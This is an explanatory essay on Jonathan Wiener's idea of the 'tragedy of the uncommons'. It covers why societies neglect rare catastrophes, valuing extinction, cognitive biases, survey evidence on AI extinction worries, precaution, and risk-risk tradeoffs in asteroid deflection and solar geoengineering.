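# Jonathan Wiener on the "tragedy of the uncommons" and neglected catastrophic risks

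## Who Jonathan Wiener is and how he separates rare catastrophes from commons problems

Jonathan B. Wiener is a professor of law, environmental policy and public policy at Duke University who studies how governments regulate risk. For about two decades he has argued that the ordinary ways in which societies correct their mistakes don't work for catastrophes so rare that there is little or no experience to learn from, such as the impact of a very large asteroid. He calls these uncommons risks, and their neglect and mishandling the "tragedy of the uncommons". The name plays on the older "tragedy of the commons", the depletion of a shared resource by users who each gain from taking more, and much of his argument depends on how the two problems differ. Some uncommons risks, but not all, are also existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or comparable permanent loss.

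### From the climate treaty to catastrophe

Wiener worked on fairly ordinary regulation before he turned to catastrophic risks. He studied economics and then law at Harvard, and clerked for Stephen Breyer, an appeals judge who later joined the Supreme Court. From 1989 to 1991 he worked at the US Department of Justice, where, according to his curriculum vitae (2026), he helped negotiate the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty that countries signed at the Rio Earth Summit in June 1992. The atmosphere is one of the largest commons, so he spent his early career on the kind of problem he would later contrast with rare catastrophes.

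He then worked at the White House under the first President Bush and President Clinton. As a staff economist and attorney at the Council of Economic Advisers, he helped draft Executive Order 12,866 of September 1993, which tells federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of their significant rules and has a White House office review them. That background shows in his later writing on catastrophe, where he argues that governments should do more about remote dangers and should decide what to do by weighing the consequences.

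Wiener joined the Duke faculty in 1994. The following year he and the risk analyst John D. Graham published *Risk vs. Risk*, about protective measures that create new dangers. In 2008 he was president of the Society for Risk Analysis, the professional body for people who estimate and manage hazards. He formerly sat on the advisory board of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to his Resources for the Future biography. Since 2025 he has advised a center at the research organisation RAND that works on catastrophic risk and on compensation. Its board also includes litigators, judges and insurance executives, according to a list RAND updated in October 2026. His most recent work applies the same approach to outer space and, in *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), to AI.

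### Why societies often solve commons problems

The ecologist Garrett Hardin named the tragedy of the commons in 1968, using a shared pasture as his example. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose ten herders graze one field. A herder who adds an animal gains $100, but the extra grazing does $200 of damage, which falls evenly on all ten. His share of the damage is only $20, so he adds the animal and comes out $80 ahead, although the group as a whole loses $100. The other nine have the same incentive. If all ten add an animal, each gains $100 and bears $200 of damage, so everyone ends up $100 worse off even though nobody was stupid or malicious.

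Wiener accepts this logic but doubts the forecast that people draw from it. He gave his reasons in a 2005 review of two books for the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*. One was *Collapse* by Jared Diamond, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Diamond examined the histories of Easter Island, the Anasazi, the Maya and the Viking settlements, among others, and argued that resource depletion had brought down their economies and governments. Of the five factors he identified, he thought a society's failure to respond to its environmental problems was the most important.

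Wiener countered this with research by economists, political scientists and lawyers, including Elinor Ostrom and Douglass North, which found that users of a shared resource often develop institutions that prevent its overuse. They can do this because people can tell when a resource is being depleted. When timber runs short, its price rises, so buyers turn to substitutes and owners have a reason to replant. Where there is no price, neighbours can still see the damage, watch one another and punish whoever takes too much. Legislatures can act too, even on a scale where neighbours don't know each other. Wiener's examples are the US Clean Air Act and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Mancur Olson's theory of collective action predicted that nobody would supply such collective goods. Wiener remarks that either the theory is wrong or these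 laws are disguised favours to special interests.

He also criticized Diamond's choice of cases. Most were societies that collapsed, and a sample with few survivors can't show which variables separate survivors from the rest. Many were islands, which may have little in common with economies open to world trade.

Wiener allows that the tragedy of the commons remains a serious threat wherever markets and institutions fail to respond to signs of scarcity, and he names biodiversity and many forests and fisheries as poorly protected resources. Visible decline gives societies a chance to act, though some waste it. They often have decades to respond, and if a first remedy fails, they can try another.

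### The catastrophe that gives no notice

The other book under review was *Catastrophe* by Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge and one of the founders of law and economics, a school that analyses legal rules by their economic effects. Posner set his threshold very high. A pandemic on the scale of the 1918 influenza, with 20 to 40 million dead, did not qualify; he meant events that could end all human life, or all life on Earth. He gave most of his attention to four:

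- the collision of a large asteroid with the Earth;
- abrupt climate change, as opposed to gradual warming;
- a particle accelerator accident that creates a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of quarks that would convert the planet into a small dense lump;
- an attack with a newly engineered pathogen against which there is no defence.

Here Wiener said that Diamond was writing about the tragedy of the commons and Posner about "what one could call" the tragedy of the uncommons, which seems to be the first appearance of the term. He argued that many commons are rescued because gradually worsening scarcity raises prices and angers neighbours, which prompts a response. Before a rare catastrophe, there may be no such scarcity. Nothing happens for a long time, and then a single event leaves little or no chance to respond. Wiener therefore found Posner's subject more worrying than Diamond's, whose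 concerns he thought markets, norms and institutions often handled well.

The same hazard can fall into both categories. Gradual warming is a commons problem, and thermometers record its progress, while an abrupt climate shift could arrive with no useful warning. Uncommons risks also differ in how much scientists can learn about them from the past. No past record exists for strangelets, but Wiener points out that earlier asteroid impacts and climate shifts left traces from which scientists can work out how often such events happen and why.

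Three years later, Wiener expanded the aside into a lecture. He gave it in Oxford on 18 July 2008 as the first talk of the day, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's opening remarks, according to the programme of the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference (2008). His summary in the conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) adds a historical claim that was not in the review, that uncommons risks loom larger as societies solve their commons problems. It also moves the emphasis from economics towards politics. Wiener had identified the missing ingredient in 2005 as chiefly a signal of scarcity that would redirect behaviour, but he now described it as the kind of visible early warning that stirs up popular politics.

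Wiener kept giving versions of the talk, to risk analysts in Salt Lake City in 2010 and at a Berlin conference in October 2014 on why societies ignore looming disasters. The Berlin conference led to a special issue of *Global Policy*, which published the full article in 2016. The issue also included pieces by Scott Barrett on when countries cooperate against catastrophe and by Susan Rose-Ackerman on the limits of cost-benefit analysis.

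*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener 2016) presents rare catastrophic risk as a distinct type of problem, one of misperception and mismanagement. Societies can overcome commons tragedies by learning from experience to act together, but they can't learn this way from rare catastrophes. Wiener attributes the neglect of these risks to psychological habits and political forces, and singles out three: unavailability, mass numbing and underdeterrence. He argues that the inability to learn from experience, more than uncertainty, makes the best case for precaution, meaning action against a risk before its harm has occurred or been proved. He thinks experts worry more than the public about uncommons risks, whereas the public tends to worry more about familiar, vivid ones. He also warns that precaution needs careful analysis, since a society can pick the wrong priorities or cause one catastrophe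 while preventing another.

The 2005 review centres the idea on a lack of warning, while the 2016 article centres it on a lack of experience, which changes what counts as an uncommons risk. Astronomers may spot a large asteroid years before it arrives, but no government has ever lived through such an impact and learned from it. Good telescopes would therefore move asteroids partly out of the category under the 2005 wording, but not under the 2016 wording. The later version seems stronger because it explains why people might fail to build the telescopes in the first place.

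The idea has changed little since then. Wiener presented it in a 2017 public lecture in Cambridge, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk billed as a talk on the psychology, politics and policy of existential risk. In *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* (2025), he and Chase Hamilton discussed the tragedies of the commons and the uncommons alongside a "tragedy of complexity", their term for the problem that arises when reducing one risk increases another.

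### What extinction would cost

When a government can't learn from experience how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, Posner proposes using the expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Wiener broadly agrees. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $1,000, so a measure that removes the chance entirely is worth buying at any price below $1,000, or somewhat above it for people who dislike risk. A government can use this method without any past disasters to study if it can estimate how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be.

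For extinction, the second number requires a price on human lives, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $70 to escape a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. This amount is called the "value of a statistical life", and US agencies used roughly $7 million for health rules when Wiener wrote the review. Posner used $50,000. He multiplied it by 12 billion people, counting the 6 billion then alive and an arbitrarily assumed 6 billion in future generations, and put the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion. Using the government's figure, Wiener got $42 quadrillion for the 6 billion living people alone, seventy times as much.

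The gap is large enough to reverse decisions. If a danger has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone in a given year, the expected loss is $600 million a year using Posner's total and $42 billion using Wiener's. Spending $5 billion a year to remove the danger would look wasteful using Posner's total but well worth it using Wiener's.

Posner arrived at $50,000 per life by assuming that people would pay almost nothing to avoid very unlikely events. Wiener's main objection is that economic theory doesn't support this step, as Posner himself recognised. People may well pay ten times less to remove a risk that is ten times smaller, but the amount they pay per expected death is then unchanged, so the value of a statistical life should barely move as a small probability gets smaller. And if people do pay next to nothing, they may simply be making a mistake, which Posner also conceded. This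 second point seems more damaging, because Posner's own book argues that people are badly disposed to take such risks seriously, and a value based on their indifference builds that neglect into the calculation meant to correct it. World poverty can't explain so low a figure either, since Wiener suggests that a global average might be around $1.5 million.

Posner offered $50,000 a life as a lower bound, to show that serious precautions pass a cost-benefit test even when lives are given an absurdly low value. His argument works for the measures that pass. But a measure that fails at that value could still be worth having, so Wiener concludes that Posner understated the case for protection.

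Wiener also raises an objection that changing the price per life would not answer. He argues that losing all of humanity differs in kind from losing a great many people. It also destroys what economists call existence value, the worth people place on something existing at all, and option value, the worth of keeping future possibilities open. He quotes the economist Michael Toman, who said that attempts to price all of nature produce a "serious underestimate of infinity".

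Wiener explains the problem with treating the value of all life as literally infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, gives infinity, so a one-in-a-million danger and a one-in-a-trillion danger come out equal, and the analyst has no reason to deal with the likelier one first. The lower the probability one is willing to consider, the more catastrophes one can imagine. As the probability approaches zero, Wiener writes, the number of scenarios approaches infinity, each with an infinitesimal chance of an infinite loss. He thinks this makes it nearly impossible to set priorities. Analysts could throw out the scenarios that don't seem "real", but he objects that dismissing a danger because it sounds far-fetched is the error Posner was trying to correct.

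Wiener proposes asking whether a risk's probability times its impact, plus a premium for risk aversion, justifies some cost of prevention, rather than whether the risk is real. That only works if the impact is a finite number, and in the review he offers no final figure. He says only that $600 trillion is much too low and that infinity is useless, which leaves an enormous range. That range may be precise enough for some decisions. He thought cost-benefit analysis might well persuade experts and funders to cancel particle accelerators and pay for asteroid detection, but that dealing with abrupt climate change and bioterrorism would also take broader social changes and new institutions.

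## Whether people and governments neglect rare catastrophes

Wiener thinks that people and officials usually fail to act on estimates of the expected loss from rare catastrophes. He blames two habits of mind, unavailability and mass numbing, and a weakness of law and politics that he calls underdeterrence. Psychologists have also found many cases in which people panic about unlikely dangers, so the claim of neglect needs some testing.

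### Dangers that nobody remembers

People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1973 by asking people whether more English words start with R or have it as their third letter. More have it as their third letter, but most people guessed the opposite, because words like "rope" come to mind more easily than words like "park".

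The same shortcut also causes "unavailability", in which people who can't think of an example of a danger conclude that it hardly matters. This is bound to happen with human extinction, since nobody can remember a disaster that left no survivors.

The best field evidence comes from floods. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's survey of the psychology for people who study catastrophes, cites 1962 work by Kates on people who live and work on flood plains. Kates found them "very much prisoners of their experience". The floods they had recently lived through seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about. People also turn down flood insurance even when subsidies price it far below its fair value.

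Dams and levees can lead people to neglect rare floods even more. Burton and colleagues reported in 1978 that these defences stop the frequent small floods, which gives people a false sense of security, so they take fewer precautions. When a flood does get through, it does so much more damage than before that average yearly damage rises, even though floods are rarer. This is a worse problem than simple forgetting, because handling small disasters well can leave a society more exposed to a large one.

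Nobody can run the same study on extinction, so applying the lesson to extinction is an inference. Yudkowsky says only that people may tend to underestimate such risks. But flood plains seem like a fairly easy case, because large floods have happened elsewhere and residents could have looked them up. If people don't extrapolate from a small flood to a big one, it would be surprising if they did better with something that has never happened.

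### When the death toll stops mattering

Mass numbing is the failure of concern to grow in proportion to the number of victims. It matters most for the largest disasters. Suppose a person's concern doubles each time the death toll grows tenfold. If an accident that kills 10 people gets one unit of concern, a catastrophe that kills 10 million gets 64 units, although it is a million times as deadly.

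Now suppose the accident is certain and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The catastrophe still has a far larger expected loss, 10,000 deaths against 10. But if the person multiplies concern by probability, the catastrophe gets 0.064 units, about a sixteenth of what the accident gets. Whenever concern grows more slowly than the death toll, it shifts attention away from the largest disasters in this way.

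An experiment by Johnson and colleagues, published in 1993 and also described by Yudkowsky, shows how badly people can track the size of a danger. The researchers asked business students about to travel from the United States to Bangkok what they would pay for terrorism insurance. The average answer was $17.19 in the group asked about the flight home, $13.90 in the group asked about both flights, and $7.44 in the group asked about the entire trip. Insurance for the entire trip covers both flights and more, yet students offered less than half as much for it as for the flight home alone. The experiment varied the extent of the cover, not the number of deaths, so it supports mass numbing only indirectly.

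Lakshya Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters polled in 2026 thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of the voters thought extinction was likely and still put two other issues ahead of AI. If concern grew in proportion to the number of victims, we would expect almost nobody to give both answers.

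Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, offers several possible explanations besides mass numbing in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016). He thinks some people find the prospect of extinction so frightening that they go into denial, while others see nothing that anyone could do about it or don't think preventing it is their job. A voter who feels helpless may understand the size of the loss and still vote on the price of groceries. The poll can't distinguish these voters from numb ones, and some respondents may not have meant what they told the pollster.

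### Nobody left to punish

The threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful only if the company expects to pay for the harm it does. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a company's work carries a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss to society is $100 million a year. But if the company owns only $10 billion, a court can take no more than that, so the company's own expected loss is $1 million a year. A safety measure that removes the danger for $20 million a year would be worth its cost to society, but the company saves an average of $19 million a year by going without it.

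An extinction would leave no plaintiff, judge or defendant, so a company that caused one would pay no damages. The people who run the company would die too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful, but only if they believe in the danger. Unavailability, the lack of examples that come readily to mind, makes that belief less likely.

Elections also encourage leaders to neglect rare disasters. A disaster that strikes once a century on average has about a 4% chance of arriving in any four-year term, so a leader who cuts spending on preparation will usually leave office before anyone can blame him. Voters also find it hard to reward a leader who does prepare. Yudkowsky quotes Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare events, as saying that anyone can add up the cost of a precaution, but if nothing happens, it is hard to tell whether the precaution worked or the disaster was never coming.

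People who warn of unlikely disasters face a related problem, since most of their warnings will look mistaken afterwards. Wiener remarked in 2005 that people typically dismiss doomsayers as fanatics, and that Hollywood's asteroid films make the danger seem silly. In the same review, he reported Diamond's argument that a warning system with no false alarms must be missing some real disasters, but also Posner's worry that false alarms would teach the public to stop listening.

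Kamin and Rachlinski showed in 1995 that people are more likely to find negligence when they know a disaster has happened. Their experiment was based on a real case in which a city decided not to hire someone to watch a drawbridge that might become blocked and cause a flood. They told all participants to call the city negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%. One group knew only what the city had known when it decided, and 76% of them thought a flood was too unlikely to require precautions. Another group also learned that a flood had occurred, and 57% of them found the city negligent. When the researchers warned a third group against hindsight, 56% still found negligence.

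After an ordinary disaster, then, courts may well be harsher than the facts known beforehand would justify, and expecting this gives cities and companies a reason to take care. They lose that reason if a catastrophe would leave no courts. Prevention then depends on the judgements people make in advance, and in this experiment about three-quarters of people didn't think prevention was worthwhile. The case involved only a local flood, so the experiment can't show how much weaker deterrence is for a global catastrophe.

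### When people worry too much

There is also good evidence that people overrate rare dangers. In 1978 Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various causes of death occur. People severely overestimated rare causes and severely underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, which killed about 16 times as many, and wrongly ranked homicide above diabetes and stomach cancer. The following year Combs and the psychologist Paul Slovic counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors closely matched the papers' selective coverage, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. The coverage may have reflected readers' interests as well as shaped them.

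Sandman argues that, other things being equal, people are more likely to overreact than underreact to an improbable disaster. He compares a hazard that kills 50 anonymous people a year across the country with one that has a one-in-ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 sometime in the next decade. Both have an expected toll of 50 deaths a year, but he thinks the public will probably accept the scattered deaths and certainly won't accept the threat to the neighbourhood. Plane crashes frighten people more than car crashes for similar reasons. This is almost the reverse of mass numbing, because concern grows when the deaths come all at once.

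Wiener conceded in 2005 that findings by Slovic, Elke Weber and others complicate the claim that people disregard unlikely catastrophes, because people sometimes neglect routine risks and exaggerate rare, dreaded ones.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because "rare" can mean two different things. Homicide is a rare way for any one person to die, but it happens every day somewhere and newspapers report it, so examples are easy to recall. There are no examples to recall of an engineered pandemic that kills billions. Sandman himself makes an exception for such cases. Citing research by Kahneman and others, he says people overestimate the odds of disasters that are unlikely but possible, but round the odds of barely possible ones down to zero. He suspects that a pandemic worse than anything in history may be the hardest risk to get people worried about.

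If this is right, the same mental shortcut can produce panic or neglect, depending on whether a vivid event has occurred. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a similar argument about American reactions to terrorism and climate change. The attacks of September 11, 2001 gave Americans a memorable example with an obvious enemy, and the Federal Aviation Administration responded by banning box cutters from planes. Yudkowsky thinks officials learned too narrow a lesson from the attacks. He also cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained both before and after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 that the government was protecting particular targets against movie-plot attacks while taking money from emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

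Climate change has no equivalent of September 11. It comes on gradually and nobody is attacking, so people have less to picture and less to be angry about. Differences in cost and in who must make the sacrifices may also explain part of the contrast. Americans do take climate change seriously at some level. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov asked 1,128 US adults to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 34% chose climate change, 26% a pandemic and 55% nuclear war. People have seen a smaller version of each, in hot summers, COVID-19 and the bombing of Hiroshima.

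The claim of neglect is therefore easiest to defend if it is about a lack of examples rather than low probability itself. That version is also narrower, since it suggests that enough news coverage could make people worry about a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Whether experts worry more than the public

AI is a good test of Wiener's claim that experts worry more than the public about uncommons risks, because it has never caused a global catastrophe and pollsters have surveyed both groups about it. The clearest evidence against his claim would be the public rating an unprecedented catastrophe as likely or as urgent as experts do when both groups answer the same question about it.

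The best-known comparison of public and expert views on AI seems at first to contradict Wiener. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts in 2024. They drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. In the survey, 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts.

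But a person can feel uneasy about AI in daily life without expecting it to kill anyone. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, a chapter of the same study, covers specific worries such as jobs, misinformation and bias. The public worried much more than the experts about job losses (56% against 25%) and about losing human connection (57% against 37%). The two groups were equally worried about bias, and slightly more experts than members of the public worried about inaccurate information. These are mostly harms that people have experienced or can easily imagine, so greater public concern about some of them is roughly what Wiener would expect.

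Polls that ask about extinction are harder for Wiener to explain. In a 2023 YouGov survey of 20,810 US adults, 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The figure was 36% in a late 2024 YouGov survey reported by MarketingProfs, and YouGov found that it rose again after March 2025.

In September 2026, AI pioneers publicly backed an Anthropic researcher's warning about human extinction (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Within a week, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covered a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.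 The polls worded their questions differently, so the numbers don't show a clear trend. Still, most Americans now say they worry about a catastrophe that nobody has experienced. Expert warnings in the news may have raised concern in the way that memories of a disaster usually do.

That doesn't yet show that the public judges the risk better than the experts do, because the two groups have mostly answered different questions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. Someone who puts that chance at 5% has good reason to tell a pollster that he is very concerned.

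*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard who were asked nearly the same question before an event about AI and extinction. But these people had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did. Public estimates of such odds are also very unstable. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, the public's median estimate fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the organisers changed how they asked.

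The closest match comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026. The institute asked AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at prediction, how likely it is that an AI-driven incident will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave it 35%. The survey supports Wiener only in part. He predicts a gap in this direction, but an incident that kills 50 people is closer to an industrial accident than to an uncommons risk.

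A better test would use another question from the same survey, about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If a representative sample of the public gave higher figures in the same format, that would be strong evidence against Wiener's prediction.

Wiener can find more support in what people treat as urgent. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans said they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll, taken before the September warnings, had AI among their top two issues. A politician who ignores the danger would disappoint most of the public but might lose very few votes, which is the political half of underdeterrence.

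The answer also depends on who counts as an expert. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least concerned about catastrophe. A technical background alone seems to make little difference. In a YouGov poll, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans.

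Wiener's prediction therefore looks more plausible for people who study the danger than for people who build the technology. But people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to choose to study it, so they would report high concern in a survey whether or not their expertise had made them more worried.

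## When precaution is justified and how its own risks should count

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should act against a serious danger without waiting for proof that it is real. The countries at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit endorsed a moderate version, agreeing that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to do something new to show first that it is safe. Wiener favours precautions against the worst catastrophes, though for a different reason from the one most supporters of the principle give, and he thinks that the precautions can be dangerous too.

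### Why not wait for proof

The best argument for the precautionary principle is that people can undo some mistakes and not others. Suppose a new chemical is worth $1 billion a year to its users but has a 10% chance of doing $50 billion of permanent damage in its first year, and a one-year study would settle whether it is harmful. A government that bans the chemical during the study gives up $1 billion, while allowing it means accepting an expected loss of $5 billion. The ban is the better choice even though the chemical is probably harmless, because the government can lift a mistaken ban next year but can't reverse the damage.

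Climate change is partly like this. *Solar Radiation Modification* (Felgenhauer, Bala and colleagues, 2022), which Wiener co-wrote, points out that carbon dioxide levels and temperatures are likely to stay high for hundreds of years unless people remove more of the gas than they emit. A government that waits until the damage is undeniable will be unable to undo much of it.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called strong versions of the principle paralyzing because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so they rule out every option. If a regulator keeps a new drug off the market until its maker proves it safe, some patients may die waiting for it. The Rio version mostly avoids this objection because it asks only for cost-effective measures, but someone still has to work out which measures are cost-effective.

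### Mistakes that nobody can learn from

Wiener bases the case for precaution on the inability to learn from experience. One good reason to do so is that almost every choice involves uncertainty. If uncertainty were enough to justify precaution, a government would have to take precautions against nearly everything and would have no way to decide where to start.

Far fewer dangers call for precaution if the test is whether a society could learn from its mistake. Regulators are uncertain about every new drug, but they can approve it for a small group of patients and watch what happens before deciding whether to allow wider use. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (2020), Wiener recommends this kind of learning for many risks and thinks it can help even with regional disasters, alongside prevention. He excludes existential risks, because trial and error doesn't work if the first error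 leaves no chance to try again.

The inability to learn is a narrower ground for precaution than irreversibility. A dam that floods a valley does permanent damage, but engineers and voters can learn from it before they flood the next valley. The Rio wording could cover the dam, while Wiener's argument gives much less reason to worry about it. Someone who loved the flooded valley may find this too narrow, since learning from the loss won't restore it. But Wiener calls the inability to learn the best case for precaution, which leaves room for others.

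The inability to learn from a catastrophe is also not enough to determine how much a government should spend to prevent it. Nobody has experienced an alien invasion, for example, and few people would pay much to prevent one. Officials still need to estimate a catastrophe's probability from theory, near-misses or traces of the distant past. Learning is also a matter of degree. Governments learned something from COVID-19 about a pandemic ten times worse, though probably not enough.

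A precaution against an unprecedented catastrophe may be unprecedented too, so nobody can learn about its side effects from experience. Wiener wrote in 2005 that it would be "ironic and mistaken" for people who worry about neglected catastrophes to neglect the ones their remedies might cause.

### How to weigh one risk against another

Graham and Wiener had worked out a method for this problem in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), mostly with ordinary health and environmental rules in mind. They call the danger that a policy is meant to reduce the "target risk". A countervailing risk is a new or increased danger that the policy causes, and a co-benefit is a reduction in some other danger. They sort countervailing risks by who bears them and whether the harm is of the same kind:

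| Type of tradeoff | Who bears the new risk | Kind of harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | The same people | The same | A hospital cures a patient's infection but gives him another |
| Risk substitution | The same people | Different | Isolation protects people from COVID-19 but makes some of them depressed |
| Risk transfer | Other people | The same | An airbag that protects adults in crashes kills a child |
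| Risk transformation | Other people or living things | Different | A sea wall protects a town from floods but damages marine life |

The classification matters partly because of fairness. A patient may reasonably trade one risk to his own health for another, but a parent won't feel the same way about an airbag that kills her child to save somebody else.

Wiener also uses airbags to show how to escape a tradeoff. American rules required airbags to protect adults, but the early ones inflated with enough force to kill children. A regulator using the method would first list the important effects of each option on everyone, including children. The regulator would then compare how likely and severe the effects are, how uncertain the estimates are, when the harm would come and who would suffer it. Finally, the regulator would look for a risk-superior move, which reduces several risks together.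 Seating children in the back and building airbags that adjust to the person in the seat were both such moves.

Graham and Wiener blamed the neglect of side effects on agencies with a single mission, officials who think too narrowly, and the absence from the decision of the people who would be harmed. But analysts can't study every side effect of a policy. Wiener's test is whether studying another one is likely to improve the decision enough to justify the study and the delay.

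Finding a countervailing risk is not a reason to abandon a policy. Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk (2025), in *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification*, stress that the new risk may be small compared with the reduction in the old one. Even when the new risk is larger than that reduction, a different policy might still reduce the target risk while creating less new risk.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2011 rule on mercury from power plants shows how much can depend on which effects analysts count. The agency estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year. It valued the reduction in mercury at only $4 million to $6 million a year, although it could put a price on only a small part of mercury's harm. But measures that reduce mercury also reduce other pollution, including fine particles that cause heart and lung disease. With these co-benefits, the agency estimated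 total benefits of $37 billion to $90 billion a year. The estimated benefit per dollar of cost was therefore less than a tenth of a cent from the priced mercury benefits alone, but roughly $4 to $9 with the co-benefits included.

### Whether the method is unfair to regulation

In 2002 the legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz argued that people who analyse risk tradeoffs pay too much attention to countervailing risks and too little to co-benefits, which makes protective rules look worse than they are. An official with this habit would look hard for any harm that mercury controls might do and ignore the tens of billions of dollars in benefits from cleaner air. The criticism also mattered politically, because Graham had recently become head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Revesz later held the same job under President Biden.

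Wiener replies that he and Graham had already called in 1995 for counting both kinds of side effect, and he credits Revesz and Michael Livermore with developing the point in more detail. Graham and Wiener returned to the subject in a 2024 chapter, *Co-Benefits, Countervailing Risks, and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, listed in Wiener's CV. Wiener's reply answers the objection to the method as he and Graham wrote it, but not to how people use it. A book called *Risk vs. Risk* may well have made readers more alert to the dangers of regulation than to its unplanned benefits.

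Other critics doubted that risk-risk tradeoffs are as common as people say. In *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs* (2008), Hansen, von Krauss and Tickner reviewed numerous environmental and health cases described as such tradeoffs. They asked why regulators had acted, why a new risk had appeared and how it could have been avoided. In some cases, the supposed tradeoff had never happened. In many others, they concluded, officials could have foreseen and avoided the new risk by looking for safer alternatives, assessing the effects properly or consulting more of the people involved. They decided that fear of tradeoffs is not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle.

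Graham and Wiener (2008) published a comment in the same issue of the journal and, after Hansen and Tickner responded, a rejoinder on the empirical evidence for tradeoffs. The two sides seem to disagree less in practice than this exchange might suggest. Hansen and colleagues also say that good decision-makers should always consider tradeoffs and try to reduce them, and if officials could have avoided many bad side effects by looking for them, that is a reason to look. The two sides differ more over how often precaution backfires. Settling that would require checking the side effects of a random sample of regulations. A review of well-known alleged failures isn't enough, because people don't write about the rules that caused no trouble.

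### Deflecting asteroids

In 2022 NASA's DART mission crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid in the first test of a way to push one off course. Wiener had warned in 2005 that trying to deflect an asteroid might worsen a collision, or break the asteroid into smaller pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth.

Wiener and Hamilton describe subtler problems in *Interplanetary Risk Regulation*. A slow push would gradually move the predicted point of impact across the Earth's surface until the asteroid was on course to miss. If the push stopped too soon, the asteroid would hit people who had been safe at the start, so the push would have transferred the risk to them. International law also gives governments an incentive not to try, because a state that fails to deflect an asteroid is liable for the damage on Earth even if it did nothing wrong, while no state has a duty to help another.

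The most serious danger is that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth might be able to push one towards it. The impact that killed the dinosaurs happened about 66 million years ago. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an asteroid that size hits once every 66 million years on average, so the natural risk is 1 in 66 million a year. If a deflection system had a 1-in-10-million chance each year of causing an equally large impact through malice or accident, it would add more than six times as much of this risk as it could remove. A tiny chance of misuse therefore matters when the target risk is also tiny. This calculation leaves out smaller asteroids, which hit far more often and can still destroy a city, so it isn't an argument against deflection in general.

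Restricting deflection technology would leave the Earth more exposed to natural impacts. Better telescopes look closer to a risk-superior move, because early warning would let governments wait to build a deflector until they need one. They wouldn't remove the tradeoff completely, since a list of asteroids that pass near the Earth would also help anyone who wanted to redirect one toward it.

Nuclear explosives make the choice harder still. *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* weighs the lower risk of a collision against the possibility that a nuclear deflection programme would make nuclear war more likely. A government that considered only asteroids would overlook the risk of nuclear war, which might be the larger catastrophe.

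### Reflecting sunlight

Wiener's most detailed work on catastrophic tradeoffs is about solar radiation modification, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting more sunlight back into space. In the best-studied version, aircraft or other vehicles would put reflective particles into the stratosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did something similar, releasing about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide and cooling the planet by 0.3 to 0.5°C over the next two years. Once the equipment exists, deployment might cost a few billion dollars a year, which many governments could afford alone.

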